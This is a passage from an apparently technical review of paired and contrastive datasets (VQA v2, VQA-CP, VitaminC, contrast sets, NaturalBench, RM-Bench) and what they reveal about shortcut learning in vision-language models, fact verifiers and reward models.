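Goyal and colleagues trained existing models on the old data, on a balanced set of similar size, and on the full balanced set. The strongest of these models, MCB, had won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | Balanced training of equal size, new test | Full balanced training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
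| Text only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 43.01% |
| Similar design, with images | 54.40% | 47.56% | 49.23% | 51.62% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% | 59.14% |

MCB's accuracy fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, but the new test set also includes the old photographs, so its accuracy on the new ones was even lower. If MCB still scored 60.36% on the 121,512 old items, it scored about 46% on the roughly 93,000 new ones. The same calculation for the text-only model gives about 32%.

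Balancing the training data without enlarging it raised MCB's accuracy by 1.86 points. Using the full balanced set, about twice as large, added another 3.06 points, so over 60% of the total gain came with the extra data. The text-only model gained almost nothing from balancing at equal size, which suggests that MCB's 1.86 points came from better use of the photographs. But the text-only model gained 1.54 points from the larger set, about half as much as MCB, so part of MCB's second gain may come from better guessing from the question.

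Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models were short of data. They did not train on twice as many ordinary examples, so we can't tell from the table whether pairs were a better use of the money. A later result is weak evidence that they were. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the model that won the 2017 challenge. Adding 485,000 ordinary questions from another dataset to VQA v2 improved it by only 0.67 points. Those questions differed in style from the test questions, though, which may explain part of the gap between this gain and the gain from pairs.

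The gain from balancing at equal size was also uneven. MCB improved by 4.5 points on yes/no questions and 3.1 points on questions about numbers, but lost 0.5 points on all other questions. Accuracy on yes/no questions had fallen most when the test changed, from 81.20% to 70.40%, so balancing helped most where the shortcut had been strongest. A balanced set of equal size contains fewer different questions if it keeps its pairs together. This may have limited accuracy on the other questions, which have more varied answers and improved only with the full set.

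Goyal and colleagues also measured pair accuracy for another model, HieCoAtt. Balanced training raised it from 13.5% to 17.7%, but the model still gave the same answer for both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%. They report no results for balanced models on the old test or on data from another source, so it is unclear whether the gain carries over to either.

*On the Flip Side* (Grand, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used the pairs to test more directly whether a model trained on VQA v2 could tell similar photographs apart. Given a photograph, a question and its answer, the task was to find the photograph that the worker had chosen among the 24 neighbours. The first method ranked the neighbours by how low a probability the trained VQA model assigned to the original answer. The chosen photograph was among the top five 22.1% of the time, compared with 20.9% for a random order. A separate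 network trained for the task reached 54.9% with the VQA model's internal features and 52.5% with features from an untrained copy. The features learned from balanced data therefore added little, although the VQA model was fairly weak and other neighbours may also have changed the answer.

### Changing the priors between training and test

Balancing did not remove all the skew in VQA v2, and its training and test sets are skewed in the same way, so a model can still improve its test score by learning which answers are common. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged both versions of the dataset to prevent this, and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions by their first few words and their answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into one group if both answers were white. They then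 put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the rearranged first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test. Models are less accurate on VQA-CP, and unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain much of the drop, because nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training.

| Model | First dataset | Rearranged | VQA v2 | Rearranged |
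|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 48.23% | 20.16% | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| SAN | 55.86% | 26.88% | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 60.97% | 34.39% | 59.71% | 36.33% |

MCB lost 26.6 points on the first dataset and 23.4 on VQA v2. The rearrangement breaks up the pairs in VQA v2, so the similar losses don't show that pairing barely helped. The two photographs in a working pair have different answers, so they belong to different groups, and one may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. The experiment shows that models learn a skewed prior when the data contain one, but not what they would have learned from intact pairs.

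VQA-CP became the standard out-of-distribution test for VQA, and scores on it rose by dozens of points. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that much of this apparent progress came from exploiting how the test was made. Answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, so a method can do well by favouring answers that were rare in training. The paper demonstrated this with random guesses based only on the first few words of the question. Guesses drawn from the inverted training frequencies scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, more than any published method, and 0.02% on everything else. VQA-CP also has no validation set, and most researchers had used the test set to choose their settings.

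The critique casts doubt on many of the proposed fixes, but not on the finding that ordinary models rely on priors. It recommends testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, which are much harder to guess.

### Training on the link between the two members

Ordinary training shuffles the examples, so the two members of a pair rarely appear together and the model never learns that they are paired. Teney and colleagues put both members in the same mini-batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the model, hoping this would help it detect small differences. Accuracy was 63.15% with this change and 63.16% without it, and the model got both members right in only about 35% of pairs. In a simplified version of the model, the change added 0.16 points, about as much as results varied between training runs.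 This is not very surprising, since regrouping the examples leaves the total loss unchanged.

A second approach adds the link between the two members of a pair to the loss itself. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. The added term is one minus the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the difference between the two members, so it is zero when the two directions coincide. If two photographs differ only in the colour of a fence, the model should respond most strongly to that colour.

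For VQA, they made their own pairs instead of using the second photographs from VQA v2. For about 7% of the training examples, they hid the parts of the image that people had looked at when answering, and marked every answer as wrong for the masked copy. On VQA-CP, the model scored 46.0% with the masked copies as ordinary training examples and 46.8% with the added term. The improvement came from yes/no questions, where guessing is easiest. Accuracy on data like the training set fell from 63.3% to 62.4%.

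The evidence from object recognition is better. Each pair consisted of a photograph and a copy from which software had erased a particular object. Average precision on the edited photographs rose from 64.0% to 65.2% with the added term, but was 63.9% when the researchers paired the photographs at random. This suggests the original pairing contained useful information, though the effect was small. Nobody in this line of work tested the added term on VQA v2's own photograph pairs.

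### Shortcuts that use the photograph

Pairing forces a model to combine the question with the photograph, but the combination can still be crude. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for such combinations in VQA v2. They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. A program then searched for words and objects that often occurred with one answer, and kept the rules that were right at least 30% of the time. It found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right 98% of the time in training and 99% in validation. It fails on a photograph with a racket when the question is about the soccer field in the background.

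The rules alone answered 42.26% of the validation questions correctly, close to a text-only neural network's 44.12%. The researchers then collected the 63,298 questions on which every applicable rule was wrong. UpDown, a widely used model, scored 63.52% overall but only 33.91% on these counterexamples. ViLBERT, a stronger model trained on additional data, fell from 67.77% to 39.24%.

These drops overstate the reliance on rules, because the counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions and more rare answers, which are harder for any model. Individual rules give more specific evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when a question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on about four. Both models gave the rule's answer all 31 times, while a text-only model never did, so the models were using the image,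 but apparently only to check for a skateboard.

Dancette and colleagues also ran their analysis on the first dataset, so the two kinds of shortcut can be compared before and after pairing. The text-only network's score fell 5.1 points, from 49.20% on the first dataset to 44.12% on VQA v2. The rules' score fell 2.4 points, from 44.71% to 42.26%. Pairing seems to have lowered the score from wording alone about twice as much as the score from simple word-and-object rules.

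The way workers chose the photographs helps explain this. Suppose the first photograph shows a tennis match and the question is "What sport is this?" A worker who picks a baseball game has made a valid pair, but the racket rule still gives the right answer for the first photograph and doesn't apply to the second. Only a photograph with a racket and a different answer would count against the rule, and the instructions didn't require one. In 2015, Zhang and colleagues predicted that pairs of real photographs would differ more coarsely than clip-art pairs and be easier to tell apart. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a paired test, returns to editing and changes just one fact that the answer depends on.

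Methods designed to reduce reliance on wording helped little against these rules. Dancette and colleagues applied seven of them to UpDown, and the best improved accuracy on the counterexamples by 0.50 points. The same methods had gained 5 to 20 points on VQA-CP.

### Can balancing remove every shortcut?

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing a dataset can't remove every shortcut, and uses VQA v2 as an example of the practice. It illustrates the problem with four phrases from a sentiment task. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. But a model can memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" means, and will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would fix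 this example, but groups of three words would still have the same problem.

Balancing every combination would not work either. In a task where the label is 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1, neither digit predicts the label by itself, but the two together determine it. Balancing the combinations as well would require adding every input again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balance removes all the shortcuts and still leaves the task learnable.

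VQA v2 does not risk balancing too much, because it balances only the text and leaves the relation between text and photograph intact. The correct answer depends on that relation, but so do the racket and skateboard rules, and balancing the text can't separate those rules from the correct answer. The argument therefore implies a limit on what VQA v2 could achieve, but it doesn't show that the effort was wasted. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation.

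Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether removing every default is desirable. If a photograph is too dark to show the colour of a banana, "yellow" is a sensible guess, and a model that has unlearned this association has lost something useful. The argument for keeping defaults is weaker for a reward model, since its task is to check an answer against the evidence, and a plausible guess may be exactly the error it should catch. They prefer to let models abstain or ask for more information when the context doesn't settle the answer. The second photographs in VQA v2 offer little practice at this, because workers had to choose images for which the question made sense.

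## VitaminC: the same claim against two versions of the evidence

People had to search for the second photograph in each VQA v2 pair, but a second version of a text sometimes exists already, because people correct and update documents. VitaminC, a 2021 dataset, takes most of its pairs from Wikipedia's edit history. Its task is fact verification, in which a model classifies whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to do either. A reward model has to do much the same when it checks an answer against a retrieved document.

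### Judging a claim without reading the evidence

The standard dataset for this task was FEVER (2018), for which online workers wrote claims based on Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was only 8 points behind the leading system that read the evidence. Accuracy without the evidence is even higher when claims labelled "not enough information" are excluded. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 79.1% without the evidence and 92.2% with it on the two remaining labels.

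Much of this comes from workers often making false claims by adding a negation to a true one. In the training data, 83% of uses of "did not" and 90% of uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. General knowledge seems to matter less. A simpler claim-only model started from pretrained word representations, which carry some knowledge of the world. Replacing them with random ones lowered its accuracy only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

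To test whether models used the evidence, the researchers built crossed pairs by hand. For example, one FEVER claim says that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence describes him as English. They wrote a second claim and a second passage in which Roth is American, so each claim is true according to one passage and false according to the other. They did this for 239 FEVER examples, producing a symmetric test set of 956 claim-passage combinations.

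Three models that had scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored only 56% to 59% on the new combinations. NSMN, the leading system, had judged all 239 original examples correctly. A system that used only the claim and got the original right would get exactly one of the three new combinations right, or 33%. NSMN's 58.7% therefore suggests that it made some use of the evidence.

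The researchers thought a training set of this kind would be too expensive, so they reweighted the existing examples to stop phrases such as "did not" from predicting a label. BERT gained 3.3 points on the new combinations and lost 1.6 on FEVER. Changing the training loss can work better. The best result listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) is a rise from 56.5% to 66.3% on the symmetric test, with a drop of 1.5 points on FEVER.

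### Taking the pairs from Wikipedia's edit history

Two years later, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built crossed pairs on a large scale in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected about 200 million revisions of Wikipedia articles, mostly popular ones. Many revisions only fix grammar or formatting, so they used a classifier to pick out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Human annotators confirmed 107,056 of them, or 35%.

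Seventy English speakers then wrote two short claims for each revision where possible. The old sentence supports the first claim and the new sentence refutes it, while the reverse is true of the second claim. If the revision only added or removed information, they wrote a single claim. Where there was no outright contradiction, the label "not enough information" replaced "refutes". This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs.

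One revision changes the estimated population of Beaverton, Oregon. Both versions of the sentence contain the comparison "almost 14% more than the 2000 census figure of 76,129".

| Claim | Evidence: 91,757 people | Evidence: 86,205 people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90,000 people live in Beaverton | supported | refuted |
| Less than 90,000 people live in Beaverton | refuted | supported |

As with other crossed pairs, neither the claim nor the evidence predicts the label by itself. This is true even though the sentence with 91,757 contradicts itself, since its 14% fits only 86,205. OpenAI's GPT-3, with six solved examples in its prompt, got both combinations with 91,757 right and both with 86,205 wrong. It called "less than 90,000" false with both versions of the evidence. A model trained on VitaminC got all four combinations right.

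Across the natural revisions, a claim-only classifier reached 50%, the same as answering "supported" every time. Shortcuts that compare the claim with the evidence are harder to exclude. A claim tends to share more words with a passage that supports it, so a model could count matching words without understanding either text. The writers were therefore told to avoid copying exact phrases and values, which is why so many claims use "more than" or "less than" with a round number. Supporting passages still overlap slightly more with their claims than refuting passages do.

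### Cheap edits to a limited range of facts

Natural revisions remove the most laborious step in building the symmetric test set, inventing a false passage for every claim, because a Wikipedia editor has already written both versions of the sentence. Annotators only need to confirm that a fact changed and write the claims. Each revision yields about three usable combinations on average. The paper gives no prices, so it is unclear how much money this saves.

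The drawback is that the claims depend on which facts Wikipedia's editors revise, so facts that rarely change, such as where someone was born or what they did for a living, are scarce. In a sample of 100 claims from natural revisions, 48% were about quantities, such as case counts or box-office earnings, and only 23% were about the properties of particular people or things. About 15% of all claims from natural revisions concern COVID-19.

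To fill this gap, Schuster and colleagues also commissioned edits. Annotators rewrote the evidence for FEVER claims so that the verdict reversed, and added a second claim, which produced another 163,180 combinations of claim and evidence. In this part, 58% of sampled claims were about particular people or things and 9% were about quantities. The commissioned edits seem to be easier for models, since a model trained on FEVER scored 84.2% on them and 58.6% on the natural revisions. But the commissioned part also uses FEVER's own claims and only two labels, both of which help that model.

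### What training on VitaminC changed

VitaminC has about 370,000 training examples. Schuster and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT on them and compared it with the same model trained on FEVER or on MNLI. MNLI is a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Every model received the same number of updates, so a larger dataset did not mean longer training.

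| Training data | FEVER | Adversarial claims | Symmetric test | Adversarial inference | Verdict changes with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.47% | 72.58% | 87.08% | 36.03% | 64.59% |
| MNLI | 70.47% | 53.52% | 78.65% | 36.38% | 63.41% |
| FEVER + MNLI | 96.81% | 69.97% | 89.75% | 37.66% | 70.44% |
| VitaminC | 75.99% | 82.51% | 94.80% | 42.66% | 89.57% |
| VitaminC + FEVER | 96.05% | 80.94% | 94.80% | 40.31% | 90.94% |

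The adversarial claims come from a competition in which teams tried to make models trained on FEVER fail. People also wrote the inference examples to fool trained models. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims on which the model changed its verdict when given contrary evidence.

The paper's headline gains are 10% on adversarial fact verification, relative to training on FEVER, and 6% on adversarial inference, relative to training on MNLI. Both figures are percentage points, and both come from the model trained on VitaminC alone, which loses 20 points on FEVER. Adding FEVER's training data reduces that loss to 0.4 points, but also reduces the two gains to 8.4 and 3.9 points. The inference test has three labels, so a score of 42.66% is not far above guessing.

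The adversarial claims are better evidence of transfer than the symmetric test, because the symmetric test was made in the same way as the commissioned part of VitaminC. These claims put the FEVER baseline at a disadvantage, since the teams looked for claims that FEVER-trained models get wrong. But training on other data is not enough to do well on them, as the MNLI model did much worse and adding MNLI to FEVER lowered accuracy.

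Schuster and colleagues also ran a control that fixed the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted examples and varied how many came from VitaminC and how many from FEVER. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric tests kept rising with VitaminC's share, so the gain doesn't depend on having more data. It could still come from something other than pairing, because the two datasets also differ in their writers and subjects. Training on VitaminC with only one version of the evidence per claim would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test.

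A trained verifier can also grade text written by other models, which makes it similar to a reward model. Schuster and colleagues had two models write claims based on Wikipedia revisions, then used their verifier to check the claims against the new version. It accepted 86% of one model's claims and 75% of the other's, while human ratings of support were 74 and 72 out of 100. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, but the gap was much larger with the verifier. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) later included VitaminC in the training data for a model that scores retrieved evidence by how strongly it points to the correct verdict.

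### Edited claims don't teach a model to read edited evidence

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, used VitaminC to test whether training on edited claims carries over to edited evidence. Their main dataset, QuanTemp, pairs real numerical claims with long evidence passages. They altered the number in each claim and left the evidence unchanged, so the original and edited claims correspond to an answer-edit pair. After ordinary training on unaltered claims, Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, was right on 95.8% of true claims but only 8.7% of claims that an edit had made false. Adding edited claims to the training data raised the second figure to 97.7%.

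They then tested the models on the natural revisions in VitaminC that change a number. These include 5,227 pairs with the same claim and two versions of the evidence.

| Training data | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pair accuracy | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% | not reported |
| QuanTemp with edited claims | 78.35% | 54.45% | 97.52% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% | 80.86% |
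| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% | 98.20% |

Training on edited claims made the model worse at following the evidence than no training. For example, it judged that "$24.9 million" supports a claim of more than $25 million. It had learned to check whether the two numbers were close, which works when the edits move the claim's number away from the evidence. This shortcut uses both the claim and the evidence, so a baseline that sees only one of them would not reveal it. VitaminC exposes it because many of its claims state a limit, and a number close to a limit can fall on either side of it.

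Aarnes and Setty conclude that handling edited claims and handling edited evidence are distinct skills. Their data only partly support this, because the datasets differ in more than whether the claim or the evidence is edited. The typical passage has 26 words in VitaminC and 535 in QuanTemp. The two specialised models were trained on similar numbers of examples, about 16,000 and 17,000, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference between them. The model trained on both datasets had twice as many examples, which may account for its small lead.

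The gain over the untrained model is also smaller than it appears in the table. That model gave no readable verdict on 704 of the 11,887 test items, and these count as errors. It scored 96.7% on the rest, only 1.4 points below the model trained on VitaminC.

The study also shows how easily data processing can break up pairs. The researchers' software normally removes examples with duplicate claims, which on VitaminC would have removed one member of every pair and cut the sample from 16,000 to 7,987. They changed the software to keep a repeated claim if its label was different.

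### Reward models that judge answers against documents

In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a test for models that judge answers based on documents. Its 2,000 pairs of answers come from human annotations and from edits by language models. Within each pair, the documents stay the same and only the answer varies. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 18 models tested, barely reached 55% on a measure that requires the judge to pick the right answer in both orders of presentation. The low score shows that the task was hard, but a judge can fail it by misreading the documents as well as by ignoring them. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), it is still unclear how much such judges use the information they are given.

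*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an evidence swap. The researchers took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question they assembled sets of ten passages, and only some of the sets included the passage needed to answer it. Four language models responded to every set, and another model labelled the responses, which yielded 1,220 preference pairs. An attempt to answer is preferred to a refusal if the needed passage is present, and the preference is reversed if it is missing. Both responses in a pair use the same passages, but the passages change between pairs.

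In 957 of the pairs, one response attempts an answer and the other refuses. The attempt is the preferred response in 610 of these and the refusal in 347, so a model that always chose the attempt would be right 64% of the time. Choosing the longer response would work about as well, since attempts average around 100 tokens and refusals around 11. True evidence-swap pairs would present the same two responses with and without the key passage, so either rule would score 50%. Here the language models wrote new responses for each set of passages, so wording can still reveal which response is right.

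Ministral-8B, an open language model, scored 59.3% on the legal pairs before training and 66.0% after training on them together with ContextualJudgeBench. When the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected responses to resemble the preferred ones in length and structure, the score rose to 84.9%. They attribute the improvement to removing the length shortcut. However, the test set also contained rewritten responses, and POVID shows that a reward model can learn to recognise signs of rewriting, so the model may have done that instead. A text-only baseline could distinguish the two explanations, but the main results don't include one.

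The refusal items in ContextualJudgeBench offer a partial check, because only some come with sufficient documents. A model with a fixed preference for answering or refusing would do well on one kind and equally badly on the other, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Skywork-Reward-8B, a specialised reward model, scored 70% with sufficient documents and 2% without. Ministral-8B scored 74% and 30% before training, and 93% and 78% after training on both datasets. A fixed preference can't explain the scores after training, though differences in wording between the two kinds of item might contribute to them.

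Franzone and colleagues also tested transfer to 500 yes/no questions about US housing law, each with the relevant statute. Before training, Ministral-8B almost always preferred "yes", and its average accuracy across questions with "yes" answers and questions with "no" answers was 50.2%. Training raised this to 67.4%. The wording of the answers can't explain the gain, since the options are always yes and no, but the model may still be able to guess the answer from the question alone. Two other models gained less than 3 points in overall accuracy, so the transfer may depend heavily on the model. Pairing each question with a second statute that reverses the answer would show how much of the gain comes from reading the law.

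## Contrast sets: small expert edits used as a test

Training on matched pairs takes thousands of pairs, but a test can work with a few hundred. Gardner and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers who build a dataset also edit some of its test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct label. Shortcuts that work on the training set tend to work on ordinary test items too, but a model that relies on them will often repeat its old answer after an edit has made that answer wrong.

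### Editing an item until its label changes

Let $x$ be a test item and $d$ a measure of the distance between items. A contrast set is any sample from

$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x') < \varepsilon\}$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of the edited item $x'$ and usually differs from the label of $x$. Gardner and colleagues don't define $d$ numerically and let experts judge which edits count as small. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. The published figures include the original item, so for sets with a single edit, contrast consistency is the same as pair accuracy.

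One text example comes from parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the word "with" belongs to "talks". If an expert changes the ending to "with great urgency", "with" belongs to "demanded" instead. A parser that relies only on the words "demanded talks with" gives both sentences the same analysis and fails the set.

The image example comes from NLVR2, where a model sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence, which is true, says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose face each other in one of the photographs. Three edits change the sentence by replacing the dogs with cats, changing the number to three, or saying the colours are different. A fourth keeps the sentence but changes the photographs, and all four make the sentence false. The fourth forms an evidence-swap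 pair with the original, so a model that ignores the photographs can't pass the set. With only the first three edits, such a model could pass if it rated the original sentence the most plausible.

### Results on ten datasets

The researchers made about 5,900 edited items for ten existing datasets. For each dataset, they tested a model that was at or near the state of the art in 2020.

| Dataset and task | Edited items | Original score | Score on edits | Consistency |
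|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2, sentences about photographs | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES, order of events | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English, parsing | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM, arguments for or against a claim | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP, reasoning with numbers in a text | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
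| Quoref, who or what a text refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES, applying causes and effects | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

All scores are percentages, but DROP and Quoref give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

For most datasets an edit took an expert one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items. On NLVR2, changing a sentence took about 30 seconds and finding a new photograph about two minutes. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allow such an edit. Checking adds to these times. The film reviews took about 70 hours for 588 edits, or roughly seven minutes each.

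Model scores fell on every dataset, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. To find out whether the edited items were harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, compared with 9.6 for the models, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (models 4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (models 15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (models 15.1). Harder or noisier items may therefore explain nearly half of the models' drop on Quoref, but little of their drop on IMDb.

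Consistency can't exceed the score on single items, so a low value needs a baseline. If the parser's mistakes on the original and edited sentences were unrelated, it would get both right in 64.7% × 46.0% = 29.8% of pairs. It got both right in only 17.3%, which means it tended to keep the same analysis when the ending changed. The same calculation for the film reviews gives 79.0%, close to the actual 77.8%, so there is little sign of that tendency there.

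### What a passed test leaves open

A model that passes a contrast set may still fail on edits the set doesn't include. Similarly, a low score from a text-only baseline doesn't show that the data are free of shortcuts.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The label says whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence and chose the words so that only the combination reveals the label:

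| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | implies | neither | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | implies | neither |
| E | neither | contradicts | implies |

Each label occurs once in every row and every column, so the code word in one sentence doesn't predict the label without the code word in the other. A model that sees both code words can predict every label correctly without using the rest of either sentence. A contrast set would reveal this if an expert rewrote a sentence to change the correct label but kept the code words.

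Real data contain weaker versions of this pattern. A BERT-based model reached 70.1% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise. In one example, the premise describes a boy "smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis says he is crying. Given only "camera" and the hypothesis, the model correctly predicted a contradiction, apparently because people in the training data smile at cameras. The experiment shows that the data contain such cues, but not how much a model with the full premise relies on them. Some of the added nouns are real evidence, such as "train" for a hypothesis about toys.

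Whether a contrast set exposes reliance on the camera cue depends on the edit. The cue still leads to the right answer if an expert changes "crying" to "smiling" in the hypothesis, but it fails if the expert makes the boy in the premise cry at the camera.

The main objection to contrast sets is that the editors decide which shortcuts the test can find. Gardner and colleagues recommend that editors list the skills a dataset should test before they start editing, avoid looking at model outputs while they edit, and record the type of each edit. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step, 53.2 when it reversed part of the question's meaning, and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. A different mix of edits would have produced a different average, so little can be concluded from the size of a drop alone. The objection is weaker when a model fails on a specific kind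 of edit that people handle easily. It also applies more to these ten sets than to the method in general, because the researchers made them after the datasets had been in use, when they may already have known what models got wrong.

### Crossed photographs and questions

*NaturalBench* relies more on models to select and write its examples. It uses pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP or a similar model, BLIP-2, had mixed up. ChatGPT then used both captions to write questions with opposite answers for the two photographs, and two people had to agree on every answer. The resulting 7,600 English items took far less work than the search through 24 photographs for VQA v2. However, many of the models tested use CLIP to process images, so this selection may make the benchmark especially hard for them.

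A group counts as correct only if the model gets all four combinations of photograph and question right. The last column below shows the group accuracy to expect if a model's mistakes were independent, which is its item accuracy to the fourth power.

| | Single items | Both photographs for a question | All four items | All four, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
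| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 falls well short of the last column because it often gives the same answer for both photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both from 2025, almost match that column. Their group accuracy is low mostly because it is hard to get all four items right, but some groups are harder than others, which could hide a remaining tendency to repeat answers. Newer models may do much better.

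Another test required models to give different answers for the two photographs. GPT-4o's accuracy on such pairs rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, while the accuracy of guessing rose from 25% to 50%. GPT-4o could therefore usually tell which photograph fitted an answer better, even when it would otherwise have given the same answer for both. Similarly, a reward model might rank two photographs correctly for each answer but still score one answer higher with both photographs because of that answer's wording.

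A low group score can also mean that a model uses an image but fails to recognize the relevant details. *NormViz* (2026), a test of reasoning about images from different cultures, reports a group accuracy of 13.4% for the small model InternVL 2B. When written descriptions replaced the images, the model reached 33.7%.

### Taking the answer out of the document

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a paired test for documents. It has 3,344 questions, each with two versions of a passage. The first contains the answer. In the second, the researchers removed, blurred or replaced the key information and changed little else. A model should answer from the first version and say it doesn't know when given the second.

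| Model | Answer present | Answer missing | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 78.4% | 82.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5% | 77.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |

Qwen3.6-27B was the best of 39 models when the passage contained the answer, but it was right on both versions for only a third of the questions. Of the 39 models, 35 answered when the passage didn't support an answer more often than they refused when it did. Sometimes they knew the answer from training and gave it even though it wasn't in the passage, which a test without pairs would count as correct. The test covers open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

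Zhang and colleagues also show why the question must stay the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on answerable questions from one source and unanswerable questions from another, and it then refused 95.6% of answerable questions from the second source. After training on both versions of each passage, it refused 10.6% of them.

### Subtle errors crossed with style

Older tests of reward models also had shortcuts. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), scores on RewardBench, the most widely used of these tests, are close to the maximum, and the format of its mathematics answers often reveals which one is preferred. The preferred answer tends to put its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "Answer".

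*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) mostly avoids such differences by having GPT-4o write both answers. For the 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a correct answer. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the rejected version says "entanglement" instead. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. Answers to the mathematics and code prompts, which make up more than half of the 1,327 prompts, are less closely matched because the correct and incorrect answers are separate attempts at the same problem.

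Liu and colleagues then rewrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" ones the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that simply preferred elaborate answers would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

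In October 2024, the leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) lists best scores of 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%, for a later Skywork model trained on tens of millions of preference pairs. Style now misleads the best reward models much less, at least for the styles RM-Bench covers.

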